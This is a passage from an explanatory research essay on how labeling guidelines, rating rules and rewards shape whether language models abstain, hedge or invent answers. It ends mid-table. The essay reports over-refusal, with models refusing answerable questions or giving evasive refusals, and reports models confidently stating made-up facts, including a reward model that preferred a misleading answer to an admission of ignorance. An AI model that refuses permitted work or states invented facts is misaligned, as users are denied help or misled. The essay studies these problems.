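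A ranking does not determine when a model should abstain, because it leaves open how much worse one outcome is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer earns $h$, and abstaining earns 0. A hedged wrong answer loses $w$ points and a confident wrong one loses $L$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a hedged answer beats abstaining when $ph > (1-p)w$, or

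$$p > \frac{w}{h+w}$$

A confident answer beats a hedged one when the extra credit for being right outweighs the extra penalty for being wrong, which gives

$$p > \frac{L-w}{(1-h)+(L-w)}$$

The two invented sets of points below both respect OpenAI's ranking.

| | Severe penalties | Mild penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
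| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −0.2 |
| Abstain when $p$ is below | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Answer without a hedge when $p$ is above | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure of the date should write "I think it was 1911" under the severe penalties and "It was 1911" under the mild ones. Comparisons between answers would not show which penalties apply either. If every labeler follows the ranking, the better outcome always wins, and the Bradley-Terry formula keeps pushing the scores apart regardless of how serious the error is.

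The Spec has changed several times since. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from factual mistakes and acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which were the problem in the Clinton example.

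The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, though he was judging the whole document and not the ranking of outcomes.

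## Fine-tuning experiments that change the label for unknown answers

Smaller experiments can show what changing a label does, whereas the InstructGPT results can't isolate the effect of the labelers' instructions. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on the same questions and change only the training answers for questions the model can't answer. Much of this work starts from an argument that John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, made in a 2023 talk.

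Schulman argued in a talk that even a correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up. The technology news site The Decoder reported two of his examples. If the fine-tuning data pair "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the model picked up that fact in pretraining, it learns only to state facts it has already learned. But if the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer "Solo" never appeared in pretraining, the model learns to answer without having the fact. Incorrect demonstrations can instead teach a model to withhold information.

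By this argument, even a true answer can be a bad demonstration if the model doesn't know it. Suppose an annotator visits an archive in Marlow Creek and finds that the library opened in 1924. Training on "It opened in 1924" can teach a model with no information about the library to state a date it doesn't know, just as training on the guess "It opened in 1911" can.

Goldberg (2023), restating the talk, said that the model may memorize this one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalize and learn to produce plausible answers whenever it lacks the facts. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had argued more broadly that a model imitating a better-informed person has to guess what the person knew, and then acts as confidently as the person did.

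### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a related idea on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Their reasoning was that fine-tuning on a familiar question can build on associations from pretraining. On an unfamiliar question there is little to build on, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution over answers with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

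$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The guess is blind because $P$ doesn't depend on the question. Suppose the unfamiliar training questions have the answers 1908, 1911, 1924 and 1930 equally often. A model that can't tell the questions apart minimizes its average loss by giving each year a probability of 0.25, which yields a loss of $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$. If all of those questions are labeled "I don't know" instead, the model can reduce the loss to zero by giving that phrase a probability of 1.

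Kang and colleagues first tested the idea on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, regardless of the right answer. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly across all four letters, the predictions moved toward an even split among all four.

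Kang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an annotation rule, using TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data.

| Version of the training data | Label on unfamiliar questions | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
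|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | True answer | More wrong answers |
| Targeted "I don't know" | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Scattered "I don't know" | "I don't know" on some, true answers on the rest | No shift toward "I don't know" |

The scattered version is the decisive control because a model trained on thousands of "I don't know" labels might simply say the phrase more often, on easy and hard questions alike. It would then give fewer wrong answers even if it had not learned when to abstain. The scattered data contained the same proportion of "I don't know" labels as the targeted data, but placed them without regard to familiarity. Only the model trained on targeted labels abstained more as questions became less familiar, so it learned when to abstain from the placement of the labels.

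This is a problem for the simple fix of adding a quota of "I don't know" demonstrations to annotation guidelines. If the demonstrations were spread over whatever questions annotators happened to receive, they would resemble the scattered data, and the model would learn the phrase but not when to use it.

### Two prices for abstaining

Schulman expected imitation to fall short here. According to The Decoder, the talk proposed using demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when. Kang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with two sets of rewards. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right earned on average

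$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

The two schemes differed only in the price of abstaining. In one, "I don't know" also cost 3 points. Guessing then pays whenever $5p - 3 > -3$, which is true of any answer with some chance of being right. In the other, abstaining cost nothing, so guessing pays only when $5p - 3 > 0$, or $p > 0.6$. (Halving all the points gives the scoring rule from the first section with a penalty of $L = 1.5$, and $L/(1+L)$ is again 0.6.)

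| Probability of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice if abstaining costs 3 | Best choice if abstaining costs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | Answer | Abstain |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | Answer | Answer |

A random guess among MMLU's four options has a 0.25 chance of being right. As questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while models that lost nothing for it increasingly abstained, as the arithmetic predicts. This happened on both MMLU and TriviaQA.

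Goldberg pointed out that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggested teaching the phrase by demonstration first. Kang and colleagues did this, starting from a model trained to say "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA and to choose an abstain option half the time on MMLU. Their result therefore shows that rewards can preserve or suppress abstention the model has already learned. If demonstrations never include "I don't know", even a well-designed reward could have few abstentions to reinforce.

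### Biographies and plot summaries

Relabeling is harder when an answer runs to several sentences, because the model may have learned some of the facts and not others. Kang and colleagues therefore used a reward model, which scores the claims in each answer. But a reward model has not learned every fact either. Their reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct when the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct, and as incorrect when they were all incorrect.

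The researchers compared two reward models for biographies and for plot summaries of books and films. They labeled the training answers using FActScore, an automated fact-checking system, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. They trained the standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. Those answers included true claims that a reward model built on Llama 2 7B could not verify, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained the other, which they call conservative, on answers from Llama 2 7B itself. That model was usually wrong about obscure subjects, so unfamiliar claims mostly came with low scores.

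| Share of generated facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The model trained with the conservative rewards generated far fewer false claims than the other two, and at least as many true ones as the supervised model. When asked for the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the conservative model gave one vague sentence about short films with puppets. FActScore both labeled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes could favor the models trained on its labels.

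The standard reward model's problem may also occur with human raters. An expert who rewards true but obscure claims could teach a reward model to favor claims the model can't check, even if every rating is correct. Kang and colleagues used no human raters and did not test this.

### Learning facts the model lacks

Schulman's argument also implies that training a model on true facts it doesn't know should harm its answers to other questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They used questions built from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They prompted the model 170 times for each question and called a fact unknown only if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown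 facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training as performance on a development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, so they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to test questions were worse. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

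Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear regression, where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples the model had learned and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the dataset was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the fine-tuning data. For example, a model that learned unknown facts about where places are could get worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

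They then took a dataset that was half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know." They report the share of test questions each model answered and its accuracy on those questions. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions each model got right.

| Training labels | Length of training | Answered | Accuracy when answering | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
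|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stop | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" on unknown facts | Early stop | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" on unknown facts | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

With the new labels, accuracy on answered questions stayed at 61.8% through the longer training, while the share answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. The experiment had no scattered control, but a model that abstained at random would have been right on about 43% of the questions it answered, so the relabeled model was clearly abstaining more often on questions it would have gotten wrong.

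The last two columns show that, at the early stopping point, relabeling reduced the share of wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%, but also reduced the share of right answers from 43.0% to 36.3%. Whether relabeling improves the model's score depends on the penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. If abstaining scores 0, the relabeled model scores higher when $36.3 - 22.4L > 43.0 - 57.0L$, or $L > 0.19$. Under a simple answer key, where $L$ is 0, the model trained to answer everything scores higher.

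### R-Tuning and the cost of a crude label

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already applied this idea in *R-Tuning*. They asked a pretrained model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They kept the true answer in every demonstration but added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Adding "I am unsure" is closer to hedging than to abstaining.

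Zhang and colleagues counted "I am unsure" as a refusal and tested R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions, some about invented concepts and others with false premises. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA refused 96% to 98% of them after R-Tuning, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and no fine-tuning is more directly relevant to Schulman's argument. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on true answers alone, lowered refusal rates in the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter models but raised them in the 7-billion-parameter one.

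A model that refuses most unanswerable questions may also refuse ones it could answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On one set of factual questions about subjects absent from training, R-Tuning raised the largest model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 out of 100 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78.1 to 74.6.

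Later researchers found that labels of this kind cause over-refusal. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which relabeling cut a model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. Zhu, Ma and colleagues give two reasons for over-refusal. First, of two questions that look almost identical to the model, one can be labeled with an answer and the other with "I don't know." Second, the model's knowledge shifts during fine-tuning. After a short round of training on questions that Llama 3 8B already handled well, it improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the right answer a probability below 0.5. A label based on the original model can therefore train the fine-tuned model to decline a question it could now answer.

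Part of the difficulty is the test used to decide what the model knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from Llama 3.2 3B, attached an "I don't know" marker only if all five were wrong, and gave more weight in training to questions the model answered reliably. Under R-Tuning's rule, the model in the same study attached the marker to 44% to 75% of its correct answers, depending on the dataset. The stricter rule and weighting reduced this to 4% to 22%, with overall accuracy slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

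The table below compares the labeling rules. The last two columns give the chance that a question receives the "I don't know" or "unsure" label, assuming that each attempt is an independent draw.

| Study | Attempts per question | Rule for the label | If the model is right 30% of the time | If the model is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Wrong | 70% | 40% |
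| Kang and colleagues | 12 | More than 6 wrong | 88% | 16% |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | 5 | All wrong | 17% | 1% |
| Gekhman and colleagues | 170 | All wrong | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Labeling questions from a single attempt marks four in ten as unknown even when the model usually gets them right. Gekhman and colleagues found that the most useful facts to train on were those the model got right only some of the time. Fine-tuning on these gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Labeling them "I don't know" therefore wastes some of the best training examples.

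### Newer models and a rival explanation

Experiments on newer models have reproduced the harm from unknown facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the birth year, death year, university and major of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every example of one attribute, such as the major, was about a person it had never seen. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it already knew. A small amount of new information did more damage when it was all the model saw about an attribute than when it was mixed with familiar examples. If the same holds for commercial training data, a specialist topic in which every demonstration is new to the model could do harm out of proportion to its size.

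Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but questioned Schulman's explanation. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts left out of fine-tuning peaked at 93% and then dropped about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. Accuracy didn't drop when they trained only on known facts. They reasoned that if the cause were a learned habit of answering without knowledge, training on any unknown facts should cause a similar drop.

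To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes. After the model was taught a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the model's internal representations of the new names became more similar to those of real cities. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on new people quickly degraded a model's knowledge of people it had learned about earlier.

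The results from Kaplan and colleagues are good evidence about why models lose facts they had, but weaker evidence about the questions in Schulman's argument, whose answers the models never had. Kaplan and colleagues measured wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, and their main experiments included no "I don't know" labels. The random codes may also have been so unlike real names that a habit of guessing about them did not spread to ordinary questions. Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions directly and found that the labels changed what the model did. Interference and a learned habit of guessing could both contribute to wrong answers.

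Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2 without changing any labels. They used a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. But protecting old knowledge doesn't by itself teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, such as one about the Marlow Creek library.

### Labels that annotators could not have written

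In all of the relabeling experiments, researchers questioned the model before deciding which questions to label "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their dataset. A human annotator sees the question and perhaps some reference material, but not what the model retained from pretraining, a problem Schulman acknowledged in the talk. An annotator who writes "I don't know" reports a gap in their own knowledge, which may not match a gap in the model's.

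| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator knows the answer | True answer, which the model can support | True answer, which may teach guessing |
| Annotator doesn't know and may say so | "I don't know", which may teach over-refusal | "I don't know", as in the targeted data |
| Annotator doesn't know and must answer | A guess, which may conflict with what the model knows | A guess, which may teach guessing |

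Letting annotators answer "I don't know" changes only the examples where the annotator lacks the answer. It doesn't affect the case Schulman described, in which a well-informed annotator writes a true answer that the model has no basis for. That case could even become more common if annotators do better research.

If annotators could admit ignorance, their labels would probably fall somewhere between the targeted and scattered versions of the TriviaQA data. Facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to models, so some of the "I don't know" labels would match questions the model can't answer. None of these experiments measured how much annotators' ignorance overlaps with the model's, so they don't show how much a more permissive guideline would help.

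The right labels also differ between models. Goldberg warned that a model trained to copy GPT's answers would make up facts where it lacked GPT's knowledge, and might decline questions that it could answer but GPT could not. Demonstrations are therefore hard to reuse unless developers check them against each new model. Llama 3's developers did this by aligning their examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

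## Rating rules that mark "I don't know" as a poor answer

Annotators who rate answers may have to decide how to score an "I don't know" from the model. Some guidelines require low marks for vague or evasive replies. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes such a rule, which Google used to evaluate Meena, a chatbot for open-ended conversation.

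Raters first judged whether a reply made sense in the conversation, rejecting anything "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong." If the reply passed, they judged whether it was specific. If someone says "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" is not specific because it "could be used in dozens of different contexts," while a reply about the player Roger Federer is. The overall score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

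To show why the second question was needed, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok." The table compares it with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft, and with people who replied to the same conversations.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Humans | 94% | 69% | 82% |

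GenericBot beats a real chatbot when replies are rated only on sensibleness. This was a practical problem at the time, since some chatbots had learned to say "I don't know" to many inputs. Those replies gave no information about what the chatbots knew, much like the scattered labels in the TriviaQA experiment. A developer who had kept only the first question could have ended up selecting for them.

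The rule is also milder than it looks, because a sensible "I don't know" still earns half a point. A reply that is both sensible and specific earns 1 point, and one that makes no sense earns nothing. In the first section's formula, this is partial credit of $a = 0.5$ with no penalty for errors, so the threshold is 0.5, compared with 0 for a simple answer key.

However, the 0.5 threshold applies to the probability that the rater accepts the answer, which may differ from the probability that it is right. Meena's raters relied on common sense. "It opened in 1911" is a sensible thing to say about the library in Marlow Creek, so a rater who doesn't look it up will probably give it full marks. "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer only if the rater notices the error.

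Meena's fixed test set contained few questions that called for an honest "I don't know". Its 1,477 short conversations were mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions and feelings, and it left out factual questions such as how fast a cheetah is. "I don't know" is a dull reply to "Do you like cats?" and hardly an honest report of missing knowledge. Even so, Adiwardana and colleagues list a momentary lack of knowledge among the reasons people's own replies were sometimes not specific.

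Google trained Meena only to predict the next words in social media conversations. It used the ratings to choose how the finished model produced replies. For example, generating 20 candidates and keeping the most probable one raised the SSA by about 10 points over generating a single reply.

Other developers used the metric for bots with narrower purposes. *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (2021) used it to rate a bot that answers questions about Covid-19 and gives a generic apology in response to any other question. That apology gets a lower rating on specificity, even though the bot is right to decline.

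### Training LaMDA on the ratings

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, did learn from such ratings. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept Meena's two questions and added a third, whether the reply was interesting. They collected ratings on 6,400 conversations, with five raters for each reply.

The instructions required raters to choose "Does not make sense" when in doubt, and "Not specific" when in doubt or "if the reply seems at all generic." The first rule could count against an invented date if it made a rater suspicious. Raters could abstain by marking "maybe," but a reply needed three "yes" votes out of five to pass, so "maybe" had the same effect as "no."

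The ratings influenced LaMDA in two ways. First, the researchers trained the model to predict how raters would judge a reply. When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidates, discards those whose predicted safety is too low, and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The user sees the candidate with the highest score. The researchers also used the same predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pretraining data down to 800,000 safe, sensible, specific and interesting ones, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them.

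The table applies the ranking formula to three possible replies about the Marlow Creek library, with invented probabilities.

| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| "It opened in 1911." | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.55 |
| "It opened in 1911, a week after the great flood." | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.85 |

The reply with the most invented detail ranks first, even though it is the least likely to be judged sensible. "I don't know" would rank above the plain date only if the date's predicted sensibleness fell below 0.60.

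Thoppilan and colleagues give a real example of such a detail. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. By their account, Miró's active years were over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition in the early 1970s.

### Specificity and invention in LaMDA

If rewarding specific replies makes a model invent more, its groundedness should fall. Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness separately. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, it is the share whose claims authoritative sources can support. "I don't know" makes no such claim, so it leaves groundedness unchanged. But it lowers informativeness, which is the share of all replies that make supported claims about the outside world.

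Both measures count the same supported replies, so together they also give the share of all replies that contain unsupported claims. If groundedness is $G$ and informativeness is $I$, the share of replies that make claims is $I/G$, and the share with unsupported claims is

$$U = \frac{I}{G} - I$$

The table gives the published scores for the largest model, which has 137 billion parameters, and the two shares calculated from them.

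| Stage of training | Specificity | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 49.8% | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71.3% | 30.0% |
| After training on quality and safety ratings | 77.1% | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74.4% | 23.9% |
| After learning to use a search tool | 79.0% | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

Training on the ratings raised specificity by 27 points, while the share of replies with unsupported claims fell by about 6 points. This suggests that penalizing vague replies does not always make a model invent more. The rule against factually wrong replies, which carried triple weight in the ranking, may have outweighed the incentive to be specific. The safety ratings, which covered harmful misinformation, may also have helped.

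The test may also have been too easy to reveal the problem. Its 784 turns came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about topics that Wikipedia covers, where a specific reply has a fair chance of being true. A specific reply about an obscure library would be harder to get right. Thoppilan and colleagues did not train a version without the specificity ratings or count how often each version said "I don't know."

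In the last stage, LaMDA learned to look up its own claims and rewrite its draft, as crowdworkers had done in the training examples. It replaced the claim about Miró with a sourced one about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement. Search mostly added supported claims and hardly changed the share of replies with unsupported claims. The raters who checked facts for this work could answer "Not Sure" when they could not verify a claim.

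### Anthropic's instruction on evasive replies

Anthropic's model declined too readily. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

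Such choices can teach a model what to avoid, but they contain few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The researchers thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on these prompts. Some early versions of the model recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of shutting down the conversation. They note that an assistant that always says "I don't know" would be harmless but "completely useless."

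In the new paper's harmlessness tests, Anthropic told workers to choose the "more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful response over the more evasive response" if both were similarly harmless. Under that rule, workers would still rank an evasive refusal above harmful instructions, but below a similarly harmless refusal that gives reasons.

The instruction applied only to comparisons between finished models. Anthropic turned workers' choices into Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers compared a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap between their harmlessness scores was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The researchers believe the new instruction narrowed the gap by raising the helpful-only model's score and lowering that of the other model, which often gave evasive replies.

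Besides the changed instruction, the new tests used improved pretrained models and workers from Surge AI, a data-labeling company, rather than from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A second measurement still supports the researchers' explanation. Late in its training, the model trained on both goals did worse on harmlessness in workers' comparisons, but a separate model that scored harmfulness directly rated it as less and less harmful. This is what one would expect if workers were penalizing the model for evasiveness as it became safer.

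The new assistant was "virtually never evasive", but the instruction to workers can't have caused this, because the assistant wasn't trained on any of those comparisons. The researchers had a model criticize and rewrite its replies to harmful prompts according to 16 written principles, and fine-tuned a model on the results. They then had another model choose the less harmful of two replies, and used those choices in reinforcement learning along with human judgments of helpfulness. The older, evasive model, however, was trained on human comparisons collected before the instruction changed.

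### Refusing harm and admitting ignorance

Anthropic's instruction concerned refusals, such as when a model won't explain how to make a weapon even though it may know the answer. A model that says it doesn't know when the Marlow Creek library opened is instead reporting a gap in its knowledge, and the date would harm nobody. Read literally, the instruction wouldn't even penalize a careful admission of ignorance, since "I can't find any record of when it opened" is more transparent than a made-up year.

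But the two kinds of reply can look the same. "I can't answer that" could be either one, and a rater who has learned to dislike it in conversations about weapons might mark it down in a conversation about libraries. A reward model trained on such ratings could make the same mistake.

Bai and colleagues tested the reward model for Anthropic's first assistant on 221 pairs of replies written by researchers, and it chose the better reply in 86% of them. In three pairs it was confidently wrong, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly favored an explanation that put the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250. (There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.) The better reply said "I don't know the answer" and suggested a Google search.

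The same project therefore produced a model that was too ready to refuse sensitive requests and a reward model that undervalued an admission of ignorance on an ordinary question. No rule told workers to penalize "I don't know." Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers also note that the reward model had trained only on replies written by models, so the human-written pairs may have been unusually hard for it. Raters' dislike of hedges could also have contributed.

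Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for both kinds of refusal inside the same models. They studied three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, another asked for something sensitive or harmful, and the other two were close variants that the model should answer.

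For each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations on the refused prompts and on their answerable variants. This difference is a direction in the model's activation space. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

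A simple classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from the model's activity also recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Differences between the two kinds became pronounced in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy." Son and colleagues conclude that the models select refusal first and the reason for it afterward.

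If so, a rule that penalizes refusals of harmful requests could weaken the shared part and make the model less willing to admit ignorance. Adding either direction to a model's activity generally made it refuse more prompts it would otherwise answer, though the effect was small in Gemma. But Son and colleagues did not test whether training against one kind of refusal reduces the other.

Their choice of training order does suggest that safety refusals and knowledge refusals can interfere with each other. When they taught safety refusals first, the models answered fewer knowledge questions correctly and lost general ability. The reverse order largely avoided both problems. This interference is a form of over-refusal, the opposite of the harm one would expect from a rule against evasive replies. The 213 sets also leave out borderline cases, because they include only prompts that all six models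 refused or answered as intended. Recognizing an invented name may be easier for a model than detecting that it lacks a fact about a real but obscure library.

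## Comparisons without a tie, and reward models that mark down doubt

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asked raters to read two chatbot replies and judge which was more helpful, on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The scale had no midpoint, so raters who thought the replies were equally helpful had to pick 4 (A is slightly better) or 5 (B is slightly better). Raters who didn't know the topic could do some light research or skip the task.

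A rater who had never heard of Marlow Creek could therefore skip a question about its library, but one who found both answers equally good, or equally bad, had to choose one. Lambert adapted the instructions partly from OpenAI's for InstructGPT, which had encouraged ties. Lambert's version defines the more helpful reply as the one the rater personally finds more useful, and doesn't mention accuracy or doubt. If a guideline also tells raters not to skip, as Google's did for its Gemini models, even raters who know nothing about the topic have to choose.

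Few human preference datasets let raters express indifference, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because a tie seems to convey no useful information. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, for example, lists one chosen and one rejected reply for every pair. In one pair, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reports that ten reward models trained on this data gave the two replies almost the same average score.

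Other developers left more room for doubt. Meta's raters for Llama 2 also had to pick a winner, but could say that it was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, raters scored each reply separately, so two replies could get the same score. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that the published version leaves out examples on which raters disagreed strongly. It also found that raters often disagreed about refusals.

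Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that adding an "I don't know" option can change the results greatly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found signs of the same behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. One rater scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. The researchers suggest that such an answer can look either balanced or evasive. They examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical replies very different scores, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference.

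### From a slight taste to a reward gap

Suppose the Marlow Creek library opened in 1924, and a rater sees two wrong answers, a plain one, "It opened in 1911," and a hedged one, "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure." The hedged answer would be more useful because it gives the user a reason to check the date, but a rater who compares only the dates will see a tie. Say 12 out of 100 raters prefer the plain answer, 8 prefer the hedged one, and 80 see no difference.

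The effect on the reward model depends on how those 80 judgments are handled. The table shows the reward gap in favor of the plain answer, and how often a model that initially hedged half the time still hedges after reinforcement learning.

| Treatment of the 80 ties | Plain wins | Hedged wins | Ties used in training | Reward gap | Hedged answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, raters split evenly | 52 | 48 | 0 | 0.08 | 31% |
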